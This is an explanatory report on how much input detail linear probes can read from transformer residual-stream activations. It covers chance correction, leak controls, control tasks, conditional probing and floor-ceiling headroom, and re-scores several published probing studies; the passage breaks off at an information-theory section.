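# How much input detail can be read from a transformer's residual activations: probe ceilings and what they show

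## Residual activations, probes and why a ceiling is wanted

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It stores the information it computes about the text in long lists of numbers called activations, which people can't interpret by looking at them. One way to find out what information activations carry is to train a much smaller model, called a probe, to recover a fact the researcher already knows, such as the text's language, its topic, or a name from three sentences back. A probe ceiling is the best score that a stated family of probes reaches, after a correction for lucky guesses. Researchers use it to estimate how much detail about the input an activation holds. Probing goes back to about 2015. Researchers found a new practical use for ceilings in 2026, after the AI company Anthropic published a method for translating activations into English and the translations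 turned out to contain many wrong names and details.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture of most current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for instance, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

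Every layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that was already there. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this as

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l}),$$

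where $x_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $X_{\le i}^{l-1}$ stands for the previous layer's vectors at all positions up to $i$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added.

Because layers only add to the stream, whatever one layer writes stays there until another cancels it. The stream therefore works as a kind of memory, though a crowded one. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. They also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads (the units of the attention part) only clear space, by reading something from the stream and writing back its negative.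 A detail can therefore be in the stream at layer 5 and gone by layer 20, so asking what "the model's activations" contain makes little sense without a layer and a position. That pair is called the read point, or "tap" in some papers. For probing, an activation is the residual-stream vector at one read point.

### What one vector can and cannot hold

The $\le i$ in the formula means that each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, which is called causal attention. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and it would learn nothing if it had access to that token. The original transformer therefore sets the attention score for every later position to minus infinity, which becomes a weight of exactly zero when the model converts scores into weights. At the first layer, position $t$ can draw on the embeddings of tokens 1 to $t$. At the second layer, it draws on vectors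 that themselves depend only on tokens up to their own positions, and the same holds at every later layer. The activation at position $t$ can therefore depend on every token up to and including $t$ but on none after it, so only the last position has access to the whole input.

Information missing from the vector at the last position may still be available to the model, because attention heads at later positions can read the earlier vectors. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states formally that heads read the states at the current and all preceding positions, and that the residual stream is the only channel between components across layers and positions. The model's working memory is therefore the whole grid of vectors. Information about a name can stay at the position where the name occurred until an attention head reads it from there.

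Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) observed a model doing this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one of them believes a container holds. The prompt ends in a colon, and the model's answer follows. They ran the model on two versions of a story, copied the vector at the colon from one run into the other, and observed how this affected the answer.

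When Prakash and colleagues copied the vector from a layer beyond 56, the model gave the second story's answer, "tea", instead of "coffee" in all 80 test cases. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was correct for neither story. Beer was the other drink in the story the model was processing, and it was in the same position as the correct drink in the story the vector came from. At those layers the vector evidently carried a pointer, something like "the drink mentioned first", and the model retrieved the drink itself only between layers 52 and 56. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. They suggest that models learn it because nothing partway through a story indicates what the question will be, so leaving details in place and storing their addresses works better than trying to carry everything forward.

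A probe for the word "coffee" at that colon in layer 40 might well find nothing, even though the model would still answer correctly a few layers later. It might also find something, because the swap shows only which content of the vector steers the answer, and the vector could still contain a trace that the model ignores. A low score at one read point describes only that vector, and the detail may be intact a few tokens earlier.

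### How to train a probe

In the notation of Belinkov's (2021) review, *Probing Classifiers*, $f_l(x)$ is the activation that a model $f$ produces at layer $l$ for an input $x$. The probe is a function $g$ that maps $f_l(x)$ to some property $z$ of the input. Training updates only $g$, and the language model stays frozen.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) has a clean example. A program writes stories from a template. It fills in a name (one of 20), a place and an object (one of 12 each), followed by a fixed sentence that marks where the activation is read. An activity and an ending (one of 8 each) come after that. A small transformer with 8 layers and vectors of 256 numbers trains on 120,000 of these stories. If a story is about Mia, a forest and a compass, does the layer 4 activation at the fixed sentence hold the name Mia?

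Dingeto fits a logistic regression to predict the name from an activation $h$. The probe computes one score per name, $s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, and converts the 20 scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training on many stories adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct name. The probe has 20 × 256 weights and 20 offsets, or 5,140 parameters, which is tiny next to the model it reads. Its accuracy is how often it picks the right name in stories it was not trained on. Guessing is right one time in twenty, so an accuracy of 5 percent counts as zero after chance correction. Dingeto trains probes for the place and the object in the same way. A probe for the activity has to fail, because the program draws the activity independently and it appears in the story only after the point where the activation is read. If that probe succeeded, it would mean that information about the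 activity was leaking into the experiment.

Real text has no neat list of 20 names, and a researcher may want to test for thousands of words at once. The usual tool is then ridge regression. Let $y_i$ be a vector with a 1 for each word that occurs in text $i$ and a 0 for each word that does not. Ridge regression finds the matrix $W$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - W h_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 .$$

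The second term penalizes large weights so that a probe with thousands of weights per word does not fit noise in the training texts. A formula gives the solution directly, without iterative training, so fitting a new probe for every layer and position takes little compute.

Most of what can go wrong comes from the split between training and test data. Two activations from the same document encode many of the same names. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the probe can score well by recognizing the document, so careful researchers keep all of a document's activations in the same set. Test data can also influence the choice of the penalty $\lambda$. Dingeto at first chose it by looking at test scores for one set of probes, then fixed it in advance and reran everything. The scores agreed to three decimals, so the leak was harmless, but there was no way to know that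 without the rerun.

All these probes are linear, meaning they compute weighted sums of the numbers in the activation. Linear probes are used partly because they take less computation, and partly because of a worry, which Belinkov traces to Hupkes and colleagues, that a more complex probe may infer things the network itself never uses. Pimentel and colleagues argue instead that anyone who wants to know how much information is in the vector should use the most powerful probe available. Both positions seem right for the questions they address, and the same disagreement applies to a ceiling measured with linear probes.

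### Specifics and gist

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of sentences such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" to check whether a description of an activation conveys anything beyond the topic. The two sentences contain the same words and concern the same kind of event, but differ in who lent the book to whom. Someone can get the gist of a text (its topic and overall meaning) entirely right and still get every specific wrong. Specifics include who did what to whom, names, numbers, dates and exact wording.

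Gist should be easier to read from a single vector than details such as names, because the text usually gives more evidence of it. In a passage on Korean court history, nearly every sentence indicates the topic, while a given minister's name may occur once. A single figure for "how much the activation holds" would not distinguish gist from detail, and a probe that identifies topics well is no evidence that the activation retains names.

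### The question that natural-language autoencoders raise

The difference began to matter in practice with the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An NLA consists of two copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation, usually from a middle-to-late layer, in place of a word embedding in a fixed prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, a copy cut off at the layer the activation came from, must rebuild the original vector from those paragraphs alone. Both first train on another model's summaries of the source texts, because otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense. Training then rewards the pair only for a small squared distance between the original activation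 and the rebuilt one. The verbalizer never sees the source text, and nothing in the reward compares its claims with that text.

The explanations are often right about themes and wrong about details. In one of Lek and colleagues' examples, the source text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation has three other names instead: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), written for general readers, the verbalizer quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that does not contain it. Anthropic advises reading the explanations for their themes and looking for independent confirmation.

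A verbalizer can get a name wrong because the activation doesn't contain it, which Dingeto calls a storage gap, or because it misreads an activation that does, which Dingeto calls a readout gap. A better verbalizer can close a readout gap but not a storage gap. When there is a storage gap, the verbalizer should output "unknown", and the missing detail has to come from another read point, if it is stored at any. The Grizzell example could involve either gap or both. Two of the invented surnames end in "-ell" like the real one, which may mean that the verbalizer recovered part of the spelling, or may be coincidence.

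The NLA's own score cannot settle the question, because a vector can evidently be rebuilt rather well from text that is almost all wrong. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers working with the open model Qwen2.5-7B started training one NLA from deliberately false summaries. By the end of training, it explained 68 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 70 percent for a normally trained NLA, but 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible.

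Probes are appealing because they read the activation directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observe that a simple linear operation presumably has less capacity to make things up than a full language model, which can infer a likely detail that the activation does not encode. If the best available probe cannot recover the name either, the verbalizer seems to have missed it because the activation does not contain it. Dingeto makes this argument about a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Probes recovered specifics only about 6 percent of the way from chance to perfect recovery, and Dingeto concludes that the missing details are largely absent from the activation.

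That conclusion goes further than the measurement supports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that linear probes may miss information that a model stores in a nonlinear form. In an appendix, Dingeto limits the ceiling to one family of readers, since the model's output layer picks up some late-layer specifics that the probes do not. A probe directly tests only whether a given reader can extract the information, not whether the activation contains it. When a probe succeeds on held-out text, and no leak or shortcut explains the success, the information is in the activation and the probe can extract it. When it fails, the information may be absent, or present in a form that this probe cannot use. Early users of the method were aware of this; Belinkov quotes one group who wrote that an unreadable property is not encoded, and then corrected themselves to "not encoded in a useful way".

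A probe's score, high or low, does not show whether the model uses the information. Ravichander and colleagues, whose work Belinkov reviews, trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task, yet probes could still read the property from the models' activations. The lookback experiment shows the opposite case, in which the model answers with a drink that the vector at the colon does not supply until the last third of the network.

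## Scoring a probe: chance, controls, floors and headroom

When a probe picks one of the 20 names in Dingeto's stories, its raw accuracy includes names it got right by chance as well as names it decoded from the activation. Before the score can serve as a ceiling, researchers have to correct for chance and then measure how much of the remaining accuracy a simpler method could achieve from the text alone, without the model.

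### Correcting for chance

Suppose a probe truly reads the name in a fraction $k$ of the stories and guesses in the others, and a guess is right with probability $c$. Its accuracy $s$ is then

$$s = k + (1-k)\,c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{s-c}{1-c}.$$

This $k$ is the chance-corrected score. With 20 equally likely names, $c$ is 0.05, and an accuracy of 10.7 percent gives a score of (0.107 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 0.06. The probe is right about twice as often as a guesser, but its accuracy is only 6 percent of the way from chance to perfect recovery. Dingeto's probes for specifics scored about the same on Qwen2.5-7B.

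The value of $c$ depends on the test data. If one name occurs in 10 percent of the stories, a probe can ignore the activation, answer with that name every time and be right 10 percent of the time. The same accuracy of 10.7 percent then gives a score of (0.107 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.8 percent. In real text, some names are usually much more common than others, so setting $c$ to one divided by the number of options tends to overstate a probe's score.

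The derivation also assumes that the probe either identifies the name or extracts no information about it. A probe that can always rule out 11 of the 20 names, but can't narrow them further, has to guess among the remaining nine. It is right 11 percent of the time, which gives a corrected score of 6 percent, but it has about a quarter of the information needed to identify the name ($\log_2 (20/9)$ is 1.15 bits, and $\log_2 20$ is 4.32 bits). A corrected score of 6 percent is therefore good evidence that the probe rarely identifies names, but much weaker evidence that the vector contains almost no information about them.

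Some researchers count a probe as right when the true answer is among its $k$ best guesses (not the $k$ used elsewhere in this report). The formula stays the same, but chance rises to $k/N$ for $N$ equally likely answers. Five different random guesses among 20 equally likely names include the right one 25 percent of the time, so a top-5 accuracy of 40 percent corrects to 20 percent. When some answers are more frequent than others, chance is the combined share of the $k$ most common answers. If the five most common names cover 45 percent of the stories, a top-5 accuracy of 40 percent is worse than chance.

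Random guessing and always guessing the most common answers can give very different baselines when the options are a model's whole vocabulary. Dingeto checked how often a ridge probe ranked the true word in its top 50 for 316 details that the verbalizer had got wrong. At the layer where the verbalizer reads, the probe did so 4.7 percent of the time. Qwen2.5 has roughly 150,000 tokens, so 50 random guesses would include the true word about 0.03 percent of the time, and the probe looks more than a hundred times better than chance. But a fixed list of the 50 most common answers is a fairer baseline, and it might score much closer to 4.7 percent.

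Other measures have zero points of their own. For yes-or-no facts, such as whether a word occurs in the text, the usual measure is AUC, the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. A probe that knows nothing gets 0.5 however rare the positives are, so the corrected score is 2 × AUC − 1. For quantities such as dates or coordinates, researchers use

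$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

which has the correction built in. Predicting the average $\bar{y}$ every time scores 0, and a worse predictor goes negative. If the measure is the average absolute error instead, the best constant guess is the median, which is why Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, compare their probes with a constant median. An accuracy of 60 percent, an AUC of 0.6 and an $R^2$ of 0.6 are therefore three quite different results. On a balanced yes-or-no question, the first two both correct to 20 percent, while the third means that the probe accounts for 60 percent of the variance.

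### Shuffled evidence and leaks

All these zero points assume the experiment is sound. The standard check is to deliberately break the link between activations and answers and rerun the experiment. This can be done by shuffling the labels before training, or by training the probe normally and then giving it an activation from a different text than the one it is scored on. The score should then fall to chance. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe for ten emotions scored 10.6 percent after training on shuffled labels, against a chance level of 10 percent.

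Dingeto had a problem with the second kind of check. The control scored each probe against the activation in the next row of the dataset, assuming it came from a different document. But activations from the same document were often in adjacent rows, so the next row often came from a few tokens later in the same document and contained the same names. The control therefore scored 0.163, well above chance. Shifting the rows by half the dataset instead of by one brought the score down to exactly chance.

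The mistake would have helped Dingeto's own thesis, because a control that still contains the right names makes the real score look weaker, and the activation then seems to hold less information than it does. A leak between training and test data has the same cause but the opposite effect, and can greatly inflate a score. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a probe that used the difference between two replies' activations to predict which reply people preferred. Every pair was in the data twice, once as the difference and once as its exact negative with the opposite label. A random split by row often put one copy in training and the other in the test set, so the probe could get the test copy right because it had trained on its mirror image. Accuracy was 84.5 percent with that split and 61.5 percent when both copies were kept on the same side.

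Leaks can also push a score down, so a result far below chance is as suspicious as one that is too good. The test set in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) contained near-copies of training examples with the opposite label, and accuracy at one layer fell to 24.4 percent on a two-way choice. Splitting the data by example raised it to 56 percent.

How much a leak matters depends on the data and the probe. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) used several questions about each of a set of scientists. Keeping all questions about a person on the same side of the split lowered the AUC of a neural-network probe on a Qwen model from 0.863 to 0.713, but lowered that of another method on the same model only from 0.887 to 0.861. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), grouping the variants of each problem changed the AUC by at most 0.003. Even documents that look unrelated can leak. *Linear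 Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) traces an inflated score to short, formulaic replies that produced identical activation vectors. Since nobody can tell in advance how much a leak will matter, and grouping takes almost no effort, there is little reason to split by row.

Shuffled controls do not catch faults that lower a score, which matter just as much when measuring a ceiling. The pipeline in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* at first inserted the beginning-of-text marker twice for Mistral-7B, and the probe scored near chance, with an AUC of 0.534. Fixing the fault changed both the AUC and the choice of layer. The first version of the human-preference experiment cut long texts at the end, which removed the part where the two replies differ. Correcting the truncation raised average accuracy from 56.5 to 60.6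 percent. The natural safeguard is to also probe for something the activation almost certainly contains, such as the current token at an early layer. If that probe fails too, the low ceiling is suspect.

### What a reader can get without the trained model

The emotion probe in *From Encoding to Generation* reached 63.6 percent accuracy at its best layer, or 60 percent after correcting for the 10 percent expected by chance. A classifier with no access to the model reached 54.6 percent using TF-IDF, a count of the words in a text that gives rare words more weight. A probe on the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, reached 54.5 percent. With 54.6 percent as the zero point instead of 10, the emotion probe's corrected score falls to 20 percent. Most of its accuracy came from the words in the text, such as sad words in descriptions of sadness.

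*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about the model's internal information only if it beats both always guessing the most common answer and a classifier trained on the prompt's text. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tests whether activations reveal a text's authorship, uses a longer list of baselines: short sequences of characters, short sequences of words, 14 surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation, and the average input embedding. It also holds out whole groups of sources and shuffles labels only within each group, so the shuffled-label control keeps any information the grouping provides about the labels.

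Text-only baselines sometimes score nearly as well as the probe. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.84 to 0.97 from TF-IDF on the responses alone, 0.01 to 0.08 below the activation probes. The paper takes the larger gaps as a sign that the activations hold information that the text does not. That seems too strong, because the model also processed the prompt and the order of the words, and a word count of the response captures neither.

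Another useful comparison is to fit the same probe to an untrained model, which has the same architecture but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends doing this many times, 100 in its experiments, to test whether the trained model falls outside the range of the random ones. In one experiment, a probe predicting the location of places still reached an $R^2$ of about 0.38 at the last layer when the embeddings were intact and every later layer was randomized. A similar check in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gave AUCs of 0.60 to 0.68 for three untrained models and 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained ones. Untrained models can score above chance partly because tokens with similar embeddings stay somewhat similar after passing through random layers. The Qwen model's AUC of 0.801 is 60 percent of the way from chance (0.5) to a perfect score, but only 49 percent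 of the way if the starting point is the untrained model's 0.608.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In the 2010s, researchers worried that a probe might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer off the activation. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They used part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads a word's vector and assigns the word one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. The vectors came from ELMo, a language model from before transformers were widely used.

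For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed. "Walk" might become a preposition wherever it occurs. There is no grammar to discover in such tags, so a probe can do well only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
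|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network can memorize nearly everything, so its 97.3 percent is poor evidence that ELMo itself computes parts of speech. Consistent with this, the network often labeled singular company names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as plural, apparently because it combined "is a proper noun" with "ends in -s". A smaller hidden layer reliably helped, but dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not.

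Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's two layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), which earlier work had taken to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But the probe's selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses the word as a shortcut to the tag. A probe on an untrained network on top of ELMo's embeddings was 96.3 percent accurate, nearly matching the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

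Control tasks drew objections fairly quickly. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need controls but point out that giving each word one fixed tag removes all ambiguity, so the control may be a fairly trivial task that looks nothing like language. Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Memorizing the labels then takes many bits, so the probe doesn't need to be tuned for selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe's capacity, which would make random tags equally learnable from any vectors. Control accuracy dropped substantially for all three kinds of probe when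 the model was randomly initialized, so it depends on the vectors too. Control tasks are still used, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

That last objection matters most for measuring input detail, because a probe must recognize the word from its vector before it can give the right random tag. Recognizing the word is a nuisance in a study of grammar, but it is what a study of input detail is trying to measure. The 92.8 percent score on the control task shows that a probe can distinguish most words using ELMo's first-layer vector at the word's own position, and subtracting that score would discard this result.

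### Conditional probing

Researchers usually account for a baseline by subtracting its score from the probe's score, which can mislead when the activation and the baseline encode different information. Suppose a vector encodes the part of speech only for uses where the word alone leaves it ambiguous, such as "walk" as a noun. These uses are a minority, so a probe on this vector scores lower than a probe on the word embedding. The difference is negative, so the vector seems to add nothing, although it encodes the part-of-speech information that the embedding lacks.

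Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the probe the baseline as well. With $B$ for the baseline vector, $h$ for the activation and $[\,\cdot\,;\,\cdot\,]$ for two vectors joined end to end, the two measures are

$$\underbrace{\text{Perf}(h) - \text{Perf}(B)}_{\text{ordinary subtraction}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])}_{\text{conditional probing}} .$$

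The second measure does not penalize the activation for lacking what $B$ already supplies. This changed the result for part of speech in RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer. Ordinary subtraction shows the information fading in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that these layers lose mainly what the word embedding had supplied, and that the part inferred from context persists into much later layers. ELMo shows the same effect on a small scale, where the ordinary measure drops from 0.20 to 0.16 bits between the first and second layers and the conditional measure drops only from 0.22 to 0.20. Conditioning did not change the trend for named entities or sentiment.

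### Floor, input ceiling and headroom

Neither subtraction accounts for how much the probe could have found. For example, a probe by Merzouk and colleagues reads the last activation of a math question and predicts how many tokens Llama-3.1-8B's answer will have. Its average error is 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for always guessing the median and 50.5 for a regression on the prompt's length and words. No prediction from the prompt could bring the error to zero, because the model samples its answers at random and their length varies. Ten answers to the same question differ from their typical length by 34.8 tokens on average. The probe therefore covers 69 percent of the range between the constant guess and this limit, but only 52 percent of the range between the regression and the limit.

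Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this kind of reasoning into a general method. Let $T$ be the target, $I$ everything the model receives as input, and $O$ some restricted part or simple description of it that the researcher chooses. Write $V$ for the variance of the target, $V_O$ for the variance that remains on average for someone who knows $O$ and makes perfect use of it, and $V_I$ for what remains for someone who knows all of $I$. The floor $F$, the input ceiling $C$ and the headroom $\Delta$ are then

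$$F = 1 - \frac{V_O}{V}, \qquad C = 1 - \frac{V_I}{V}, \qquad \Delta = C - F .$$

So $F$ is the best $R^2$ available from the restricted input. Garg calls it a floor in the sense that a score below it proves nothing, although a bad probe can certainly score lower. The input ceiling $C$ is the best $R^2$ available from the whole input, and no probe on the activation can beat it, because the model computes the activation from that input. If the probe's own $R^2$ is $P$, the normalized score $U$ is the share of the headroom that it recovers:

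$$U = \frac{P - F}{C - F} .$$

This is the chance-correction formula again, with the floor in place of chance and the input ceiling in place of 1.

Headroom can disappear, and then the probe's score says nothing about the model. Garg proves that this happens in two ways. Let the target depend on $O$ and on a hidden variable $Z$, and let $X$ be the additional evidence in the input from which one could infer $Z$. The headroom measures how far the best prediction of $T$ moves, on average, when $X$ arrives. The prediction hardly moves if the target barely depends on $Z$ (weak target sensitivity), or if $X$ reveals little about $Z$ (weak identification). The corresponding bounds are

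$$\Delta \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[L(O)^2\, \text{Var}(Z \mid O)]}{V} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta \le \frac{M^2\, \text{MI}(X; Z \mid O)}{2V},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $\text{Var}(Z \mid O)$ is the variance of $Z$ that remains once $O$ is known, $L(O)$ limits how fast the target changes with $Z$, $M$ limits how far it can change in total, and MI is the mutual information, the amount that $X$ reveals about $Z$ to someone who already knows $O$.

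Suppose the target is the country where a story takes place and the hidden variable is the city. If $O$ already includes "in France", the city's name adds no information about the country, so the floor rises to the ceiling. If the text gives no clue to the city or the country, the ceiling drops to the floor. This second case also applies to the activity in Dingeto's stories, because it appears only after the read point.

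### The meta-analysis test

Garg tested the method on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of studies. Each example has 32 studies. Study $i$ reports an effect $x_i$ and its sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the model must estimate the overall effect. The true effects also differ between studies, with a variance $\tau^2$ which the model is not given. A good estimate weights each study by $1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$, so the model has to infer $\tau^2$ from the spread of the reported effects. The probe's target is the logarithm of the summed weights. $O$ contains only the sampling variances, and $I$ adds the reported effects. Both reference points have exact values because Garg wrote the program that generates the data.

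In the new data, sampling noise made up a median of 71 percent of the variance, up from 31 percent. The largest model's prediction error rose twelvefold, and the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40. Anyone who saw only these numbers would conclude that the model's internal representation had broken down.

| | Floor | Input ceiling | Headroom | Probe $R^2$ | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
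| Original data | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 78% |
| Shifted data | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 82% |

The ceiling had fallen by almost half because, with that much noise, no method can estimate $\tau^2$ very well from the reported effects. The probe still recovers about the same share of what remains. When the target is $\tau^2$ itself, the raw score falls from 0.64 to 0.34, but the share stays at 84 to 85 percent.

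This rules out a fault in the representation, but the model may still make poor use of what its activations contain. The model's error rose from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of an ideal statistician who knows $\tau^2$. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because nobody can know $\tau^2$ from such data. A probe score cannot show how much, if any, comes from poor use of the activations.

Conditional probing alone would have led to the wrong conclusion here. With linear probes throughout, the gain from adding the activation to $O$ fell from 0.58 to 0.31, and the headroom, also estimated with linear readers, fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The gain was 95 percent of the headroom both before and after the shift. Dividing by headroom therefore corrects the interpretation, and it works with either kind of subtraction. In theory, the conditional version is never the smaller of the two, because it does not penalize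 the activation for dropping parts of $O$.

The 95 percent figure comes from an estimate of the ceiling that is too low. The exact ceiling on the original data is 0.82, but the best linear reader of the full input reached only 0.63. The linear probe on the activation scored 0.60, which recovers 95 percent of the headroom if the ceiling is 0.63 but about 73 percent if it is 0.82. A ceiling estimated by training a reader will usually be too low, because the best reader tried is usually worse than the best one possible. A ceiling that is too low inflates the share of headroom recovered, and so does a floor that is too low.

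### Four well-known studies, scored again

Garg then applied the method to four published studies of language models. The floors come from classifiers that use only the input text, mostly as counts of short character or word sequences. The true ceiling is unknown for most of these targets. Predicting a city's location from its name, for example, takes knowledge of geography that the probe's training data cannot supply. Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which can make a positive share too low but never too high. The floors are probably too low, which makes the shares too high, so the shares are approximate.

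| Study and target | Floor | Published or repeated probe | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography: places worldwide ($R^2$, Llama-2 7B / 70B) | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| Geography: places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| Geography: places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
| Othello: black or white, linear probe (accuracy) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello: black or white, nonlinear probe | 0.80 | 0.89 | 45% |
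| Othello: mine or theirs, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth: number comparisons to translations (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| User's age (accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11% |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 27% |

Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama-2 represents where places are. Much of a place's location can be predicted from the spelling of its name alone, since many names contain the name of a state or sound like a particular language. The probes still score well above this spelling baseline worldwide and within the US. They don't in New York City, because names there often contain a borough or a number, which accounts for the whole score. The same study's probes for dates recovered 75 to 86 percent of the headroom for songs, films and books, 46 to 58 percent for historical figures and 21 to 54 percent for news headlines.

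Li and colleagues trained a transformer on move sequences from Othello, a board game in which a move flips the opponent's discs, and found that probes could read the board from its activations. Garg's floor uses who placed a disc on each square but ignores flips, and the linear probe for black and white scores below it. If the floor uses only the square's position and the move number, it drops to 0.62 and the same probe seems to recover 33 percent of the headroom, so the result depends heavily on what $O$ includes. Nanda and colleagues found that the model encodes each disc relative to the player whose turn it is. With those labels, a linear probe recovers 92 percent of the headroom above Garg's more demanding floor, and the claim that the model tracks flips looks solid.

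The third study, by Marks and Tegmark, found a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. On most of its datasets, wording alone predicts truth about as well as chance. On two sets of number comparisons, wording alone reaches 0.97 and 0.99, so a probe's success within those two sets shows little. Transfer to other datasets is the better test, because a text classifier trained on the number comparisons scores about chance on Spanish translations (0.49), while the published probes reach 0.97. In some transfers the cues reverse, so a classifier trained on "larger than" statements gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, which gives a floor of 0.00. Garg sensibly does not compute a share when the floor is far below chance.

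Chen and colleagues predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A word-count classifier on the same conversations scores 0.92 to 0.98. Language models wrote these conversations while playing users of a given kind, and they evidently made the attribute obvious. The word-count classifier leaves so little headroom that a difference of a point or two becomes a large share of it (−24 percent for education), so the raw scores are the better guide here. Garg concludes that the study cannot show whether the model builds an internal picture of its user.

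The same numbers also help show how much input detail an activation retains. The word-count classifier sees the entire conversation, so its score of 0.98 for age is a lower-bound estimate of the input ceiling. A probe that matches this score has recovered about as much from the model's activations as word counts recover from the whole text. Its score is 97 percent after correcting for the chance level of 25 percent. This is strong evidence that the activations retain the detail, but only weak evidence that the model inferred anything.

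A floor for detail therefore has to be computed from text that leaves out only that detail. For the minister's name in a passage on Korean court history, $O$ would be the passage with the name blanked out. A reader of that text could still guess a common Korean surname and sometimes be right. The input ceiling is close to 1, because the full passage contains the name. Dingeto's control uses another document's activation, which gives a lower floor because it removes the topic along with the name. A probe can beat that floor by recognizing Korean history and guessing a common Korean surname, so part of a small corrected score for names may reflect the passage's gist rather than the name.

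## What theory allows a probe score to bound

Suppose a probe picks the right name out of 20 in 10.7 percent of held-out stories, a corrected score of 6 percent, and the experiment has no leaks. We can use information theory to calculate fairly exactly the least information about the name that the activation must contain, but we can say almost nothing about the most it could contain. This is why researchers can disagree about what the same low score means.

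### From the text to the probe's guess

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a property $T$ of the input and an activation $h$,

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t) \ln p(t), \qquad I(T;h) = H(T) - H(T \mid h).$$

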